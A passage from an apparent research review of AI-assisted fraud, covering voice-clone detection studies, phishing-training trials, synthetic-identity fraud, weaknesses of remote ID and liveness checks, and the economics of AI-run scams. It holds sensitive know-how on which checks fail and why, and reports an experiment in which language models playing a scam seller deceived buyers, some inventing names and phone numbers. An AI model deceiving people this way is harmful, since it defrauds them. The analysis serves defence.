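Once listeners become suspicious, they have to judge whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 300 people, who heard one clip at a time and labelled it real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, and the listeners had heard two examples of each kind beforehand. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

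Listeners therefore called about a third of the genuine voices fake. Suppose a father receives 1,000 calls in his son's voice, ten of them from fraudsters using a clone. At these rates, he would suspect six of the cloned calls and 323 of the genuine ones. His feeling that a voice is artificial is very weak evidence of fraud, though it may be reason enough to check before he sends any money.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they tried to tell real voices from fakes made by 138 speech systems. They caught 71.2% of the fakes and correctly accepted 64.1% of the real voices, compared with 72.9% and 72.7% in a 2021 version of the game. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, almost the same rate that Barrington and colleagues found.

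Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes but have become more distrustful of real speech. But distrust alone would have led players to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. They seem to have become both more suspicious and worse at telling real voices from fake ones. The 2021 game also seems to have used different real recordings, which may account for part of the change.

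*Can You Tell It's AI?* tested listeners on scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, in which a caller claiming to be from the tax office or a lottery asked for bank details. Half the clips were synthetic, and half were recordings of two American men reading the same scripts. Listeners correctly identified clips as real or synthetic 37.5% of the time, which the paper describes as reliably worse than guessing.

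That description is misleading because listeners could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as a mistake. The paper's results for each clip imply that between 38 and 73 of the 352 answers were "uncertain". Without them, listeners were right 42% to 47% of the time, much closer to guessing. The researchers' measure of how well listeners could distinguish the two kinds of voice was also about zero, which indicates no ability to tell them apart rather than a tendency to get them backwards.

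Listeners in the experiment took "um", pauses, stuttering and audible breathing as signs of a human speaker, and a smooth or monotonous voice as a sign of a machine. The researchers had written the same "ums" and hesitations into the scripts for both the human and synthetic clips, so these cues couldn't help listeners tell them apart. Most listeners labelled six of the eight synthetic clips human. Listeners labelled five of the eight human clips AI more often than human, perhaps because the two men speaking were audibly reading aloud. The synthetic voices were stock voices, so the experiment can't show how well people recognise an imitation of a particular person.

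Such cues sometimes work. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, every listener correctly classified the same six clips, all of which were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". But background noise didn't generally predict whether listeners would be right, and a fraudster can easily add it to a call.

### How a real call differs

In most of these experiments, people knew that some of the voices were fake and could give them their full attention. A parent who answers the phone at work expects a real person and may be distracted, so people are probably worse at spotting synthetic speech in unexpected calls than in the laboratory. Barrington and colleagues avoided part of this problem in the identity test by not telling listeners about the clones. But their listeners still had to compare voices carefully, whereas a caller who says "Dad, it's me" has already suggested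 who is speaking.

A parent also knows the voice far better than any of these listeners did. Tang and Groh's volunteers couldn't name the speaker in 78% of their answers. People match unfamiliar voices by comparing how they sound, but recognise familiar ones from long-term memory, which is much more accurate. A parent should therefore be harder to fool.

Knowing the speaker doesn't guarantee protection, however. Gohsen and colleagues describe a study in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom the listeners knew. The listeners recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. They could answer "no idea", so in some of the other cases they may have been unsure rather than deceived. Hearing a professor lecture is also quite different from living with someone for 20 years, and none of these experiments cloned the voice of the listener's own child or parent.

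A poor phone line probably helps the fraudster. Traditional telephone connections remove much of the high-pitched sound, including some of the flaws that could expose a clone. They also remove details that parents might use to recognise their child, but parents make allowances because they know people sound different on the phone. None of these experiments played clones over a telephone line, so the size of this effect is unknown.

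Crying has a similar effect, because it distorts a voice and gives the listener an innocent explanation for anything odd. Clones may be bad at conveying emotion, though. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A barrier or a booster?* that Mandarin speakers identified emotions more accurately and faster in human voices than in AI ones. If the same is true of distress calls, a cloned sob might sound slightly wrong. But a listener who can't identify the emotion in a voice won't necessarily notice that the voice is fake, and the caller has usually just told the frightened parent what the emotion is supposed to be.

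Fear may also stop people from listening carefully. To test the effect of distraction, Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge clips while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 68% when they only listened. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the task is a very weak substitute for the fear of hearing that your son is in jail.

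Finally, a listener in an experiment can't question the speaker. A parent can ask the caller about a shared memory, which tests his knowledge instead of his voice. Barrington and colleagues also suggest asking open-ended questions, because their listeners judged longer clips more accurately and did better with spontaneous speech than with sentences read from a script. When the researchers tried to separate these two effects with 30 more people, the results were inconclusive.

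Fraudsters can avoid most of this risk by using the cloned voice only briefly, as in the Martinez case, where the mother had little time to notice a flaw and no chance to ask her daughter anything.

### Whether training helps

Practice seems to make people slightly better at spotting fake voices. In Müller and Choong's game, players saw the right answer after every clip. They were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 were right 71% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. The gain may be overstated, because people who were good at the game had more reason to keep playing.

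Other results on training are mixed. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment with English and Mandarin recordings in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. Gohsen and colleagues cite another study in which training sessions improved detection. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, the nine listeners who had taken cybersecurity courses misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with about 10.3 for the others, but those courses may not have covered cloned voices.

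The best evidence on awareness training comes from phishing emails, because employers can send fake ones to thousands of people and count the clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital had randomly divided them into five groups. People in four of the groups saw one of four kinds of training page when they clicked on a link, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

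On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to that rate. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital also required a general annual security course, but people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

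The average drop of 1.7 points probably understates how much the training helped people who saw it. Employees saw a training page only after clicking, so the training groups included many people who hadn't yet seen one. If a third of them had seen a page by the time a typical email arrived, for example, the same average would imply a drop of about five points among that third.

More than half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of cases. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were shown one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is only because more careful people finish such lessons, since people who finished a page of plain advice showed no such benefit.

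An earlier trial found that training might do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues offered voluntary training to a random half of a company's employees after they fell for a simulated phishing email. In the training half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. According to Ho and colleagues, a later experiment by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training brought small improvements. But emails that only warned of consequences for future mistakes worked just as well, so the training may have helped mainly by reminding employees of the risk.

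Teaching people to listen for clones is unlikely to work much better. Someone who doubts an email can reread it and check the sender's address, but usually can't replay what a caller said. Advice about cues also goes out of date. For example, anyone who had learned that machines don't say "um" would have been worse off in the scam-call experiment.

Training could instead teach people what to do when a caller asks for money or information. Calling back on a known number, for example, works even if the clone is perfect. The ViKing experiment gives this approach some support, because participants disclosed much less when they had clear instructions about what to keep confidential.

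## Invented people and forged proofs of identity

A parent can expose a caller who poses as their son by ringing the son's usual number. But a bank has no such number for a new customer who applies online. It has to use a photo of a driving licence, a selfie and a few personal details to decide whether the customer exists. If the bank accepts a fraudster's application, he gains an account that he can borrow from or use to receive stolen money.

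In synthetic-identity fraud, a criminal makes up a person, often from a mixture of real and false data. This differs from ordinary identity theft, in which the criminal poses as a real person, for example to borrow money using that person's credit record. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* (2021) describes synthetic-identity fraud as combining personal information "to fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain.

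### The scheme before AI

A fraudster in the United States might attach a real Social Security number, which lenders use to look up a person's debts, to an invented name and date of birth. Payments Dive explains that some fraudsters combine details stolen from several people. The invented person has no credit record, so lenders offer very little at first. The fraudster borrows small sums in that name and repays them on time until lenders raise the limits. Then, perhaps after two years, the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

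An invented customer who pays for two years and then stops looks to the lender much like a real one who lost his job. The name belongs to no real person, so nobody complains that a stranger has borrowed in it. The real owner of the Social Security number may notice only when she applies for credit, and a child won't do that for years. According to CU Times (2019), experts told the Federal Reserve that lenders underestimate how many of their customers are synthetic identities. The FBI's complaint totals probably miss most of this fraud too, since they depend on victims' reports.

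Estimates of the losses are therefore rough. Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge* reports a Federal Reserve estimate that US lenders lost $6 billion in 2016, at an average of $15,000 per case, which implies about 400,000 cases. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites a figure from the anti-fraud company FiVerity of more than $35 billion in losses in 2023.

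*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) gives $35 billion as a global total, whereas the $6 billion covers only American lenders, so the two figures don't show that losses grew sixfold. Even two American estimates might count different things. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* says the Fed brought together 12 fraud experts in 2020 because the industry defined the fraud in several ways and so reported it inconsistently.

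A Federal Reserve article on payments security repeats an outside report's finding that synthetic-identity fraud rose eightfold in 2025. Figures like this often come from companies that sell identity checks and count the suspicious applications their own software flagged. That count rises when criminals try more often, but also when the company improves its detector or gains a client that attracts many fraudsters. Most of the counted attempts also failed, so rapid growth is a good reason to investigate but doesn't measure losses.

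### What generative AI adds

The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* warns that AI can automate the creation of invented identities and produce supporting content that makes them look authentic. A language model could give an invented accountant a CV, a professional profile and years of consistent posts about accountancy. The Federal Reserve also expects criminals to use AI to run transactions at several banks at once, building up the invented person's credit.

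Lenders trust a credit record partly because it is old, so a fraudster who uses AI still has to wait for an invented borrower's record to age. But AI lets one fraudster manage hundreds of invented borrowers during that wait.

Image generators can also produce a portrait of somebody who doesn't exist. Investigators can't trace it to a real person's social-media page, as they might with a stolen photograph. But banks have caught some fake customers by searching for their photos and finding them in online galleries of AI-generated faces.

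How much AI has contributed to forged documents is less clear. The best-known seller was the website OnlyFake. According to the Justice Department's *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, admitted selling more than 10,000 digital fakes. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the site took $1.2 million and offered driving licences for all 50 states and passports for 56 foreign countries. Das and colleagues put the price at about $15 per document. At that price, $1.2 million would have bought 80,000 documents, so either the site sold far more than 10,000 or many customers paid more.

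Das and colleagues describe these documents as AI-generated, and OnlyFake itself advertised "neural networks". But Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, thinks the site probably put new names and portraits into ready-made templates and used AI at most for details such as faces and signatures. Images from a similar service, VerifTools, contained traces of ordinary editing software. The timing also fits this explanation, because OnlyFake opened in 2021, before good image generators were widely available.

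Vinogradov also tried to make documents with several image generators, including Flux 2 and Nano Banana Pro. The generators reproduced the layout and colours but smoothed away fine security patterns and garbled tiny lettering. He judged the results by eye and didn't submit them to any bank's checks, so his test shows that an expert with a clear image could spot these fakes, but not whether a bank would. He concedes that a blurred or badly lit photo hides the same flaws.

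Generators also had trouble with some scripts. When Das and colleagues tried 200 times to insert text into identity cards, the generators got the characters right in 98% of English fields but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. This weakness offers little protection to a country whose documents use only the Latin alphabet, and better models may soon remove it.

Some forgeries only have to convince a person who glances at them. Das and colleagues cite reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used AI in 2025 to forge South Korean military identity cards for spear phishing. People who receive such emails are unlikely to check the card for details such as microprinting.

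### Fakes shown to a camera and fakes fed into the data

Remote identity checks usually examine an identity document, compare its portrait with a selfie, and test whether the face belongs to a person who is present, which is called a liveness check. A fraudster can try to deceive these checks in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show a real camera something false, such as a printed card, a mask or a screen displaying someone else's face. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed a false image or video into the data the checking service receives.

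A camera records signs of a physical fake. A photo of a printout shows the texture of the ink and paper, and a photo of a screen often has wavy interference patterns. An injected image has neither, so software trained to spot these signs may miss it. The service can instead look for traces of editing or for evidence that the picture didn't come from a real camera. Some services, for example, flag webcam add-ons that can play a recording in place of live video.

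### What banks and regulators have reported

In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) warned that banks had been sending it more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023. Many of these reports involved altered or invented identity documents. In some cases, criminals had opened accounts with documthat banks suspected were AI-made, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

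Florêncio and Herley argued that a shortage of money mules limits what thieves can do with stolen bank logins. Invented account holders could weaken that argument, because a fraudster who can create them needs fewer mules, and so pays less in commission and runs less risk of a mule going to the police. FATF's case of criminals using deepfakes to pass a provider's checks and get cryptocurrency wallets also suggests this.

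But FinCEN gave no number of accounts or sum of money, so its alert shows that this happens but not how often. Banks also caught many of the fakes when they rechecked customers' documents, sometimes because of unusual activity on the account, such as money being sent abroad as soon as it arrived. If a bank closes an account after its first large transfer, that account is no more durable than a money mule's. Later counts of these reports will also be hard to interpret. FinCEN asked banks to label them with a special term, so the count could rise simply because more banks learned to use it.

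Singapore's central bank issued similar guidance in September 2025. According to Vinogradov's summary, the bank warned that criminals could use face-swaps and forged documents to open accounts, and encouraged financial institutions to verify holograms and other security features. Institutions can do this by asking for a short video of the customer tilting the document, because a hologram, unlike a flat copy, changes with the angle. The guidance also recommends checking documents against trusted records, which would expose a licence that no authority had issued, even if the image looked perfect.

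### How well remote checks work

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial systems on volunteers and on fake documents from its investigators' laboratory. In its 2025 tests, it set a maximum acceptable rate for each kind of error and kept the companies anonymous. The table draws on Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. "Active" liveness checks require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while "passive" ones analyze a picture or video without such instructions.

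| Check | Systems tested | Stopped enough fakes | Accepted enough genuine users or documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Document checks did worst. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine document. The best system, apparently made by Microblink, accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*. The genuine documents came only from Maryland and California, and a bank sees many more designs. The results also don't separate AI-made fakes from others, so they don't show how much AI has helped forgeries pass.

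Weak document checks are particularly useful to fraudsters who invent people. A fraudster who poses as a real woman has to imitate her face, and a good liveness check may catch the imitation. But if he has invented "Robert Hale", he can put his own photograph on Hale's forged licence, and the licence is the only fake he has to present. His selfie will match the photograph, and he will pass the liveness check because he is a live person in front of the camera.

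Liveness checks limit how many people a fraudster can invent using his own face, because a bank that compares new customers with existing ones may notice that several accounts share it. To open a hundred accounts, he needs a hundred faces, so he must recruit people or use synthetic faces. A deepfake that passes a liveness check therefore mostly saves him the cost of accomplices.

A fraudster can also keep trying. If a document check accepts one fake in ten and each attempt is independent, someone who applies ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

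The liveness results vary almost as much. The best passive system, made by Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than DHS allowed. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier round in which testers made more than 1,200 attacks on 21 systems. Four systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, and the worst missed 88%. A bank's protection depends heavily on which product it buys, and a vendor's claim to offer "liveness detection" is weak evidence of quality.

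These were presentation attacks, so good results don't show that a system can resist injected video. That gap is serious for deepfakes, because a fraudster with a convincing synthetic face has strong reason to bypass the camera.

Strict checks also turn away honest customers. For *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detection systems. The companies had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting with staff helping, seven of the nine kept rejections below 3% on every phone. Four stayed below 3% when volunteers took selfies with an automatic app, and only one did in dim light. One system that rejected nobody in office light rejected 66% of people in dim light on an iPhone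 14.

Howard and colleagues' results help explain why attacks succeed, although this experiment didn't test attacks. A bank that keeps losing honest customers because they apply from dark rooms will be tempted to make its system more lenient, which would let more fakes through.

Errors also accumulate when a service combines several checks. DHS tried more than 3,000 combinations of systems in its earlier round of tests, and only 5% verified at least 90% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. DHS withheld the error rates for spotting fake documents to avoid helping fraudsters, but the official in charge called them "quite large".

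Publicly available software does worse than the best commercial products. Das and colleagues used AI editing to make 140 fake identity cards, printed them on plastic and photographed them with four devices. In June 2026 they tested nine detectors, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were no longer the newest. At their normal settings, the detectors accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. When the researchers adjusted them to accept only 1% of the fakes, every detector rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards. No bank could use a check with that rejection rate, though the exact rates are uncertain because the sample contained only 136 genuine images.

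### Job applicants who were somewhere else

Employers who hire remote staff have the same problem as banks. North Korean programmers have exploited it to get jobs at American companies and earn money for their government. In one of the largest cases, Christina Chapman of Arizona helped them pose as Americans. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports that the scheme used 68 stolen identities and defrauded 309 US businesses.

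Because the names and records belonged to real Americans, this was closer to ordinary identity theft than to synthetic-identity fraud. But the employee each company thought it had hired was still partly invented, because he combined a real American's identity with someone else's skills.

According to Fortune (2025), Chapman kept the workers' company laptops at her home, installed software that let them log in from abroad, and filled in identity forms. The laptops made the workers appear to be in the United States, where their employers had sent the machines. She charged $176,850 for this work, about 1% of the $17 million the scheme brought in.

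Other cases have a similar division of labour. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports that two Americans each received 18 months in prison for hosting laptops in their homes. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received 60 months for selling stolen identities to North Koreans who found work at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. In April 2026, a court sentenced two more Americans to 108 and 92 months for a scheme that used over 80 identities to get jobs at more than 100 companies (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026).

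None of this work requires AI. A language model could have helped the workers write applications, answer interview questions in fluent English or do the job once they had it. Face-swapping software could have helped them match a stolen identity on a video call. These convictions are poor evidence of how often that happened, because they concern stolen identities and hosted laptops. Even with a perfect deepfake, the workers would have needed someone like Chapman to receive the laptops in Arizona. If an employer had insisted on handing over the laptop in person, the gang would have had to send someone who looked like the applicant in the interview.

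## What impersonation costs and what still limits it

Christina Chapman charged about 1% of what the North Korean programmers brought in, but the scheme couldn't have run without someone in her position. The price of an input is a poor guide to how much it limits a fraud. Generative AI has made some inputs nearly free, but how much a fraudster gains from this depends on what the other inputs cost and whether he can get enough of them at any price.

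### A formula for the fraudster's profit

A simple formula gives the expected profit from one campaign:

profit = *N* × (*r* × *q* × *m* − *c*) − *F*

*N* is the number of people the fraudster contacts. The response rate, *r*, is the share of them who click, reply or stay on the phone, and the conversion rate, *q*, is the share of responders who pay. The sum taken, *m*, is what he keeps from each victim after paying mules and launderers. The cost per target, *c*, covers writing and delivering the message, plus the average time spent on people who respond. Fixed costs, *F*, such as software or a fake trading site, don't depend on how many people he contacts.

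AI most clearly lowers *c*, because software can replace hours of research, writing and talking. Better messages can raise *r*, more persuasive conversations can raise *q*, and automation lets one person handle a much larger *N*. AI has less effect on *m*, which depends mostly on how much money victims have and how much of it the fraudster can move. It may also raise *F*, since somebody has to build the system.

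If *r* × *q* × *m* is greater than *c*, each additional target adds to the fraudster's profit, so he does best by contacting as many people as he can. If it is smaller, contacting more people increases his losses.

### Tailored emails at three cents each

Czybik and colleagues estimate that their tailored emails to 4,010 people cost about $120, or three cents each. Renting a graphics processor for 50 hours accounts for $100 of this, and web searches for the other $20.

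Automated tailoring cost $30 per 1,000 emails delivered, and those emails got 104 clicks. Generic emails cost almost nothing to write and got 39, so each of the 65 extra clicks cost 46 cents. In the fairer comparison, which includes only people about whom public information was available, generic emails got 59 clicks and each extra click cost 67 cents. Hand-written emails got 242 clicks per 1,000, but at seven minutes each, writing 1,000 would take 117 hours. Each click beyond the 104 from automated emails would take about 51 minutes of work.

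The extra clicks are profitable only if enough of them lead to a payment. Heiding and colleagues value a successful phishing attack at $136, based on industry estimates. At the middle of their three conversion rates (2.35%), a click is worth $3.20, well above the 67 cents each extra click costs. At the lowest (0.6%), it is worth 82 cents, which leaves a profit of 15 cents. Below about 0.5%, automated tailoring costs more than it brings in.

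The table applies these values to 1,000 delivered emails, using the 59 clicks for generic emails. Labour costs $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues give as the global average wage. The figures leave out delivery costs and the work of turning a click into money.

| Conversion rate | Profit, generic | Profit, automated tailoring | Profit, written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $48 | $55 | −$65 |
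| 2.35% | $189 | $302 | $511 |
| 7.9% | $634 | $1,087 | $2,338 |

At the lowest conversion rate, tailoring a thousand emails adds only $7. At the other two, writing by hand is more profitable than using software, provided labour is this cheap. At the middle rate, software becomes more profitable once labour costs more than about $4 an hour. But a senior phishing researcher wrote the emails in the experiment, and a worker earning $2.25 an hour might not do as well. Software is also faster. One processor can produce a thousand emails in about 13 hours, and a fraudster who needs them sooner can rent ten processors.

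### Where "up to 50 times" comes from

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They measure profit per hour of the attacker's time, minus what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. In the 2024 version of their paper, with the highest conversion rate and an average Russian wage of $5.47, automated emails yield $338.60 an hour and human experts earn $6.10. This 55-fold difference is probably the source of the claim.

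The 2026 version uses the global average wage instead, and the same comparison gives $341.90 for AI against $9.40 for the experts, or 36 times as much. At the middle conversion rate, the figures are $98.00 and $1.20, or 82 times as much. The ratio varies this much because the experts' profit is close to zero after subtracting their wage. Without that subtraction, AI earns about 30 times as much per hour in both cases.

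Almost all of this thirtyfold difference comes from an assumption about how long each email takes. The expert and automated emails got nearly the same click rate, but Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes of work for each expert email and one minute for each automated one. However, the experts wrote a single email and sent it to all 24 people in their group. If the half hour covers all 24 copies, each one takes 75 seconds, and the experts earn about $277 an hour, compared with $342 for AI.

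A more varied audience would need more versions, but the calculation combines the cost of writing to each person individually with the click rate for the same email sent to many people. The calculation for generic phishing has the same problem. Heiding and colleagues count 15 minutes for each copy of a text adapted from ordinary spam, although a real spammer writes the text only once, and this is why they find that generic phishing usually earns less than a normal job.

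Profit per hour is also hard to interpret when software does the work. On these assumptions, the AI user sends 60 emails an hour and the expert sends two. Per target, AI is only 1.2 times as profitable as the expert at the highest conversion rate and 2.7 times at the middle one. A fraudster therefore gets the much larger hourly gain only if he can find 30 times as many equally responsive targets.

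Their estimates also rely on the 54% click rate among volunteers who were expecting marketing emails. That rate affects how many people a fraudster must target to recover the cost of building the software, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 (260 hours at $62 an hour). The right-hand column of the table uses the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig instead and keeps everything else the same.

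| Conversion rate | Targets needed at a 54% click rate | Targets needed at a 10.4% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 15,700 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 66,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never breaks even |

In the last case, each email loses a fraction of a cent, so sending more doesn't help. But Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools had become routine on criminal forums by 2026, so the building cost has probably fallen since 2024.

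### What a call or a chat costs

ViKing's attack calls cost Figueiredo and colleagues an average of 38.5 cents each. Dividing this by the share of calls that succeeded gives 50 cents per success among people given no warning and $1.16 among those given the strongest one. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of the cost.

The participants in that role-play had all agreed to take the calls. If only one real call in a hundred worked, each success would cost $38.50. That is still little compared with what many frauds take, but a success here means a disclosed password or phone number, which the fraudster must still turn into money.

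Human callers may even have been cheaper than ViKing at 2024 prices. The average attack call lasted 109 seconds and used about 35 cents of AI services, not counting the phone line, which is about $11.60 per hour of talking. A call-centre worker who was always on the phone would have been cheaper if they cost less than that. A worker who spent half the shift waiting for someone to answer would have had to cost less than $5.80 an hour.

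Text is much cheaper. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current language models play a marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a delivery fee of $70 in advance, or $35 if the buyer objects. The same model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment for four of the models and about 13 cents for Claude Opus 5.5, the model that got paid least often.

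The buyers were programs instructed to act as if they wanted the furniture, so the success rate is weak evidence of how people would respond. The costs are more informative, because a conversation of the same length with a person would cost about as much. Even if only one person in a hundred paid, the software would cost at most about $1.50 per payment.

These prices raise doubts about whether trafficked workers are still cheaper than AI, as insiders said they were in interviews with Gressel and colleagues that ended in 2025. If a compound spends $10 a day on a worker who chats with 100 people, it spends ten cents per person per day, enough to pay for six of the conversations in Squire's experiment. But in most of those conversations, the buyer paid by the third or fourth turn. A romance lasts for weeks, and the model has to reprocess some of the earlier conversation each time it replies.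 Software is probably now cheaper for short chats, but the comparison is less clear for long ones.

### Why scammers wanted sceptics to stay away

Herley explained absurd scam emails by the cost of false positives, people on whom the scammer spends effort and gets nothing. *Why Nigeria?* (StatsChat, 2012) summarises his argument that sending the email costs little, and that the largest cost comes from dealing with people who reply and later realise it is a scam. When very few people will pay, these false leads can use up all the profit, so a story that keeps sceptics away can be worthwhile even if it also loses some victims.

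A made-up example shows how this works. A scammer sends a million emails at no cost, and each victim pays $1,000.

| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 500 | 10,000 |
| People who pay | 50 | 100 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | $40,000 | −$100,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs 10 cents to handle | $49,950 | $99,000 |

The plausible story yields twice as many victims, but it loses money when people handle the replies, because 9,900 of the replies don't produce a victim. It becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $5. Schneier and Raghavan expected language models to bring about this reversal.

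By lowering the cost of a conversation, software also makes it profitable to pursue people with little money and people who will probably see through the scam. If a conversation costs $20, pursuing someone who would lose $70 is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%. If it costs 10 cents, a chance of one in 700 is enough.

Squire's experiment included buyers of this second kind, the "guarded" buyers, who didn't want to pay strangers in advance without some sign that the seller was a real person they could find again. They paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model went along with the scam, compared with 87–92% for the other buyers. Some of the sellers persuaded them by inventing a name and phone number. A busy human scammer might have given up on such buyers, but software can keep trying even if most of them never pay.

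Scammers were still trying to avoid false leads in 2025. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied dropped unpromising targets early. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which used a language model to pose as a victim, describes Nigerian scammers who wrote "alaye" early in a conversation, a code word that lets fraudsters recognise each other before they waste time. They would have little need for it if software did the chatting at almost no cost.

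However, *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which analyses scam messages shared on Reddit, found that scams requiring a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely available. This fits the idea that AI has made scams that depend on conversation cheaper to run. But the timing is weak evidence, because scam compounds staffed by human workers could have produced the same rise.

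Defenders can add to the false leads that waste scammers' time, as bots that pose as victims do. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models this contest formally and examines when attackers' adaptations make such decoys less useful. One obvious adaptation is to have software talk to the decoys. The decoys would then waste little of a scammer's time, but they could still reveal which account he wants the money sent to.

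### Accounts, phone numbers, delivery and cash-out

Most impersonation tools are cheap. According to the bottleneck view, lowering the cost of conversation only makes a fraudster run out of something else sooner. Squire points out that a working version of the furniture scam would also need a real listing, an account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money.

| Input | Price | Reported by |
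|---|---|---|
| Web domain for sending email | about $1, enough for roughly 100 emails | Heiding and colleagues |
| US phone number | $1.15 a month | Figueiredo and colleagues |
| Identity for registering a social-media account | $70–100 | Gressel and colleagues |
| Copy of a fake investment site | a little over $200 | Gressel and colleagues |

The cost per target of these inputs depends on how long they last. If a fraudster buys an identity for $85 and contacts 1,000 people before the platform closes the account, he pays 8.5 cents per person, nearly three times what Czybik and colleagues paid for tailoring. If the platform closes the account after 50 people, he pays $1.70 each. Platforms can therefore raise a fraudster's costs far more by finding fake accounts quickly than a language-model company could by doubling its prices.

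Sending a million emails would take 10,000 domains, which would cost $10,000, while tailoring the emails with AI would cost $30,000. If the price of tailoring fell by 90%, the domains would cost more than three times as much as the AI. But domains don't seem to be scarce. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* cites evidence that one technology company in the Philippines supplied them to hundreds of thousands of scam platforms.

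The content of AI-written emails doesn't seem to hinder delivery much either. Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 emails against the university's spam filter, which flagged only one. Filters also blocked none of the AI-written emails that Heiding and colleagues sent, although they had blocked several ordinary phishing texts in pilot tests.

Both campaigns were small, however. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught theirs by looking for repeated sender names. Someone who sends millions of emails has to keep changing names, domains and servers, so each email may cost more to deliver than these experiments suggest.

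The cost of cashing out is harder to estimate. In Florêncio and Herley's old example, the mule keeps 10% of the stolen money, which would be $13.60 on a payment of $136. At the Braunschweig click rate and the middle conversion rate, a fraudster needs about 410 tailored emails to get one such payment. Tailoring them with AI costs about $12, roughly the same as the mule. On a theft of $10,000, the mule would take $1,000, so for large thefts the cost of moving money is likely to matter much more than the cost of messages.

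A commission reduces the profit from each victim, while a shortage of mules limits how many victims' money the fraudster can move. The formula above doesn't account for such a shortage, so it holds only if the thousandth payment is as easy to launder as the first. That may be roughly true for cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues cite more than $75 billion laundered through scam-linked accounts in four years, so any limit on cryptocurrency laundering must be very high. Bank transfers may be different. Tracking what launderers charge could show whether they are, because commissions should rise as scams multiply if criminals are running short of ways to move money.

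### Cheaper, better or more independent models

The formula can also show which improvements in AI would help fraudsters most. The table starts with a batch of 1,000 automated emails, the Braunschweig click rate, the middle conversion rate, a payoff of $136 and $10 worth of domains. It assumes that a worker earning $2.25 an hour spends half an hour on each person who clicks, which is a guess, and it leaves out fixed costs.

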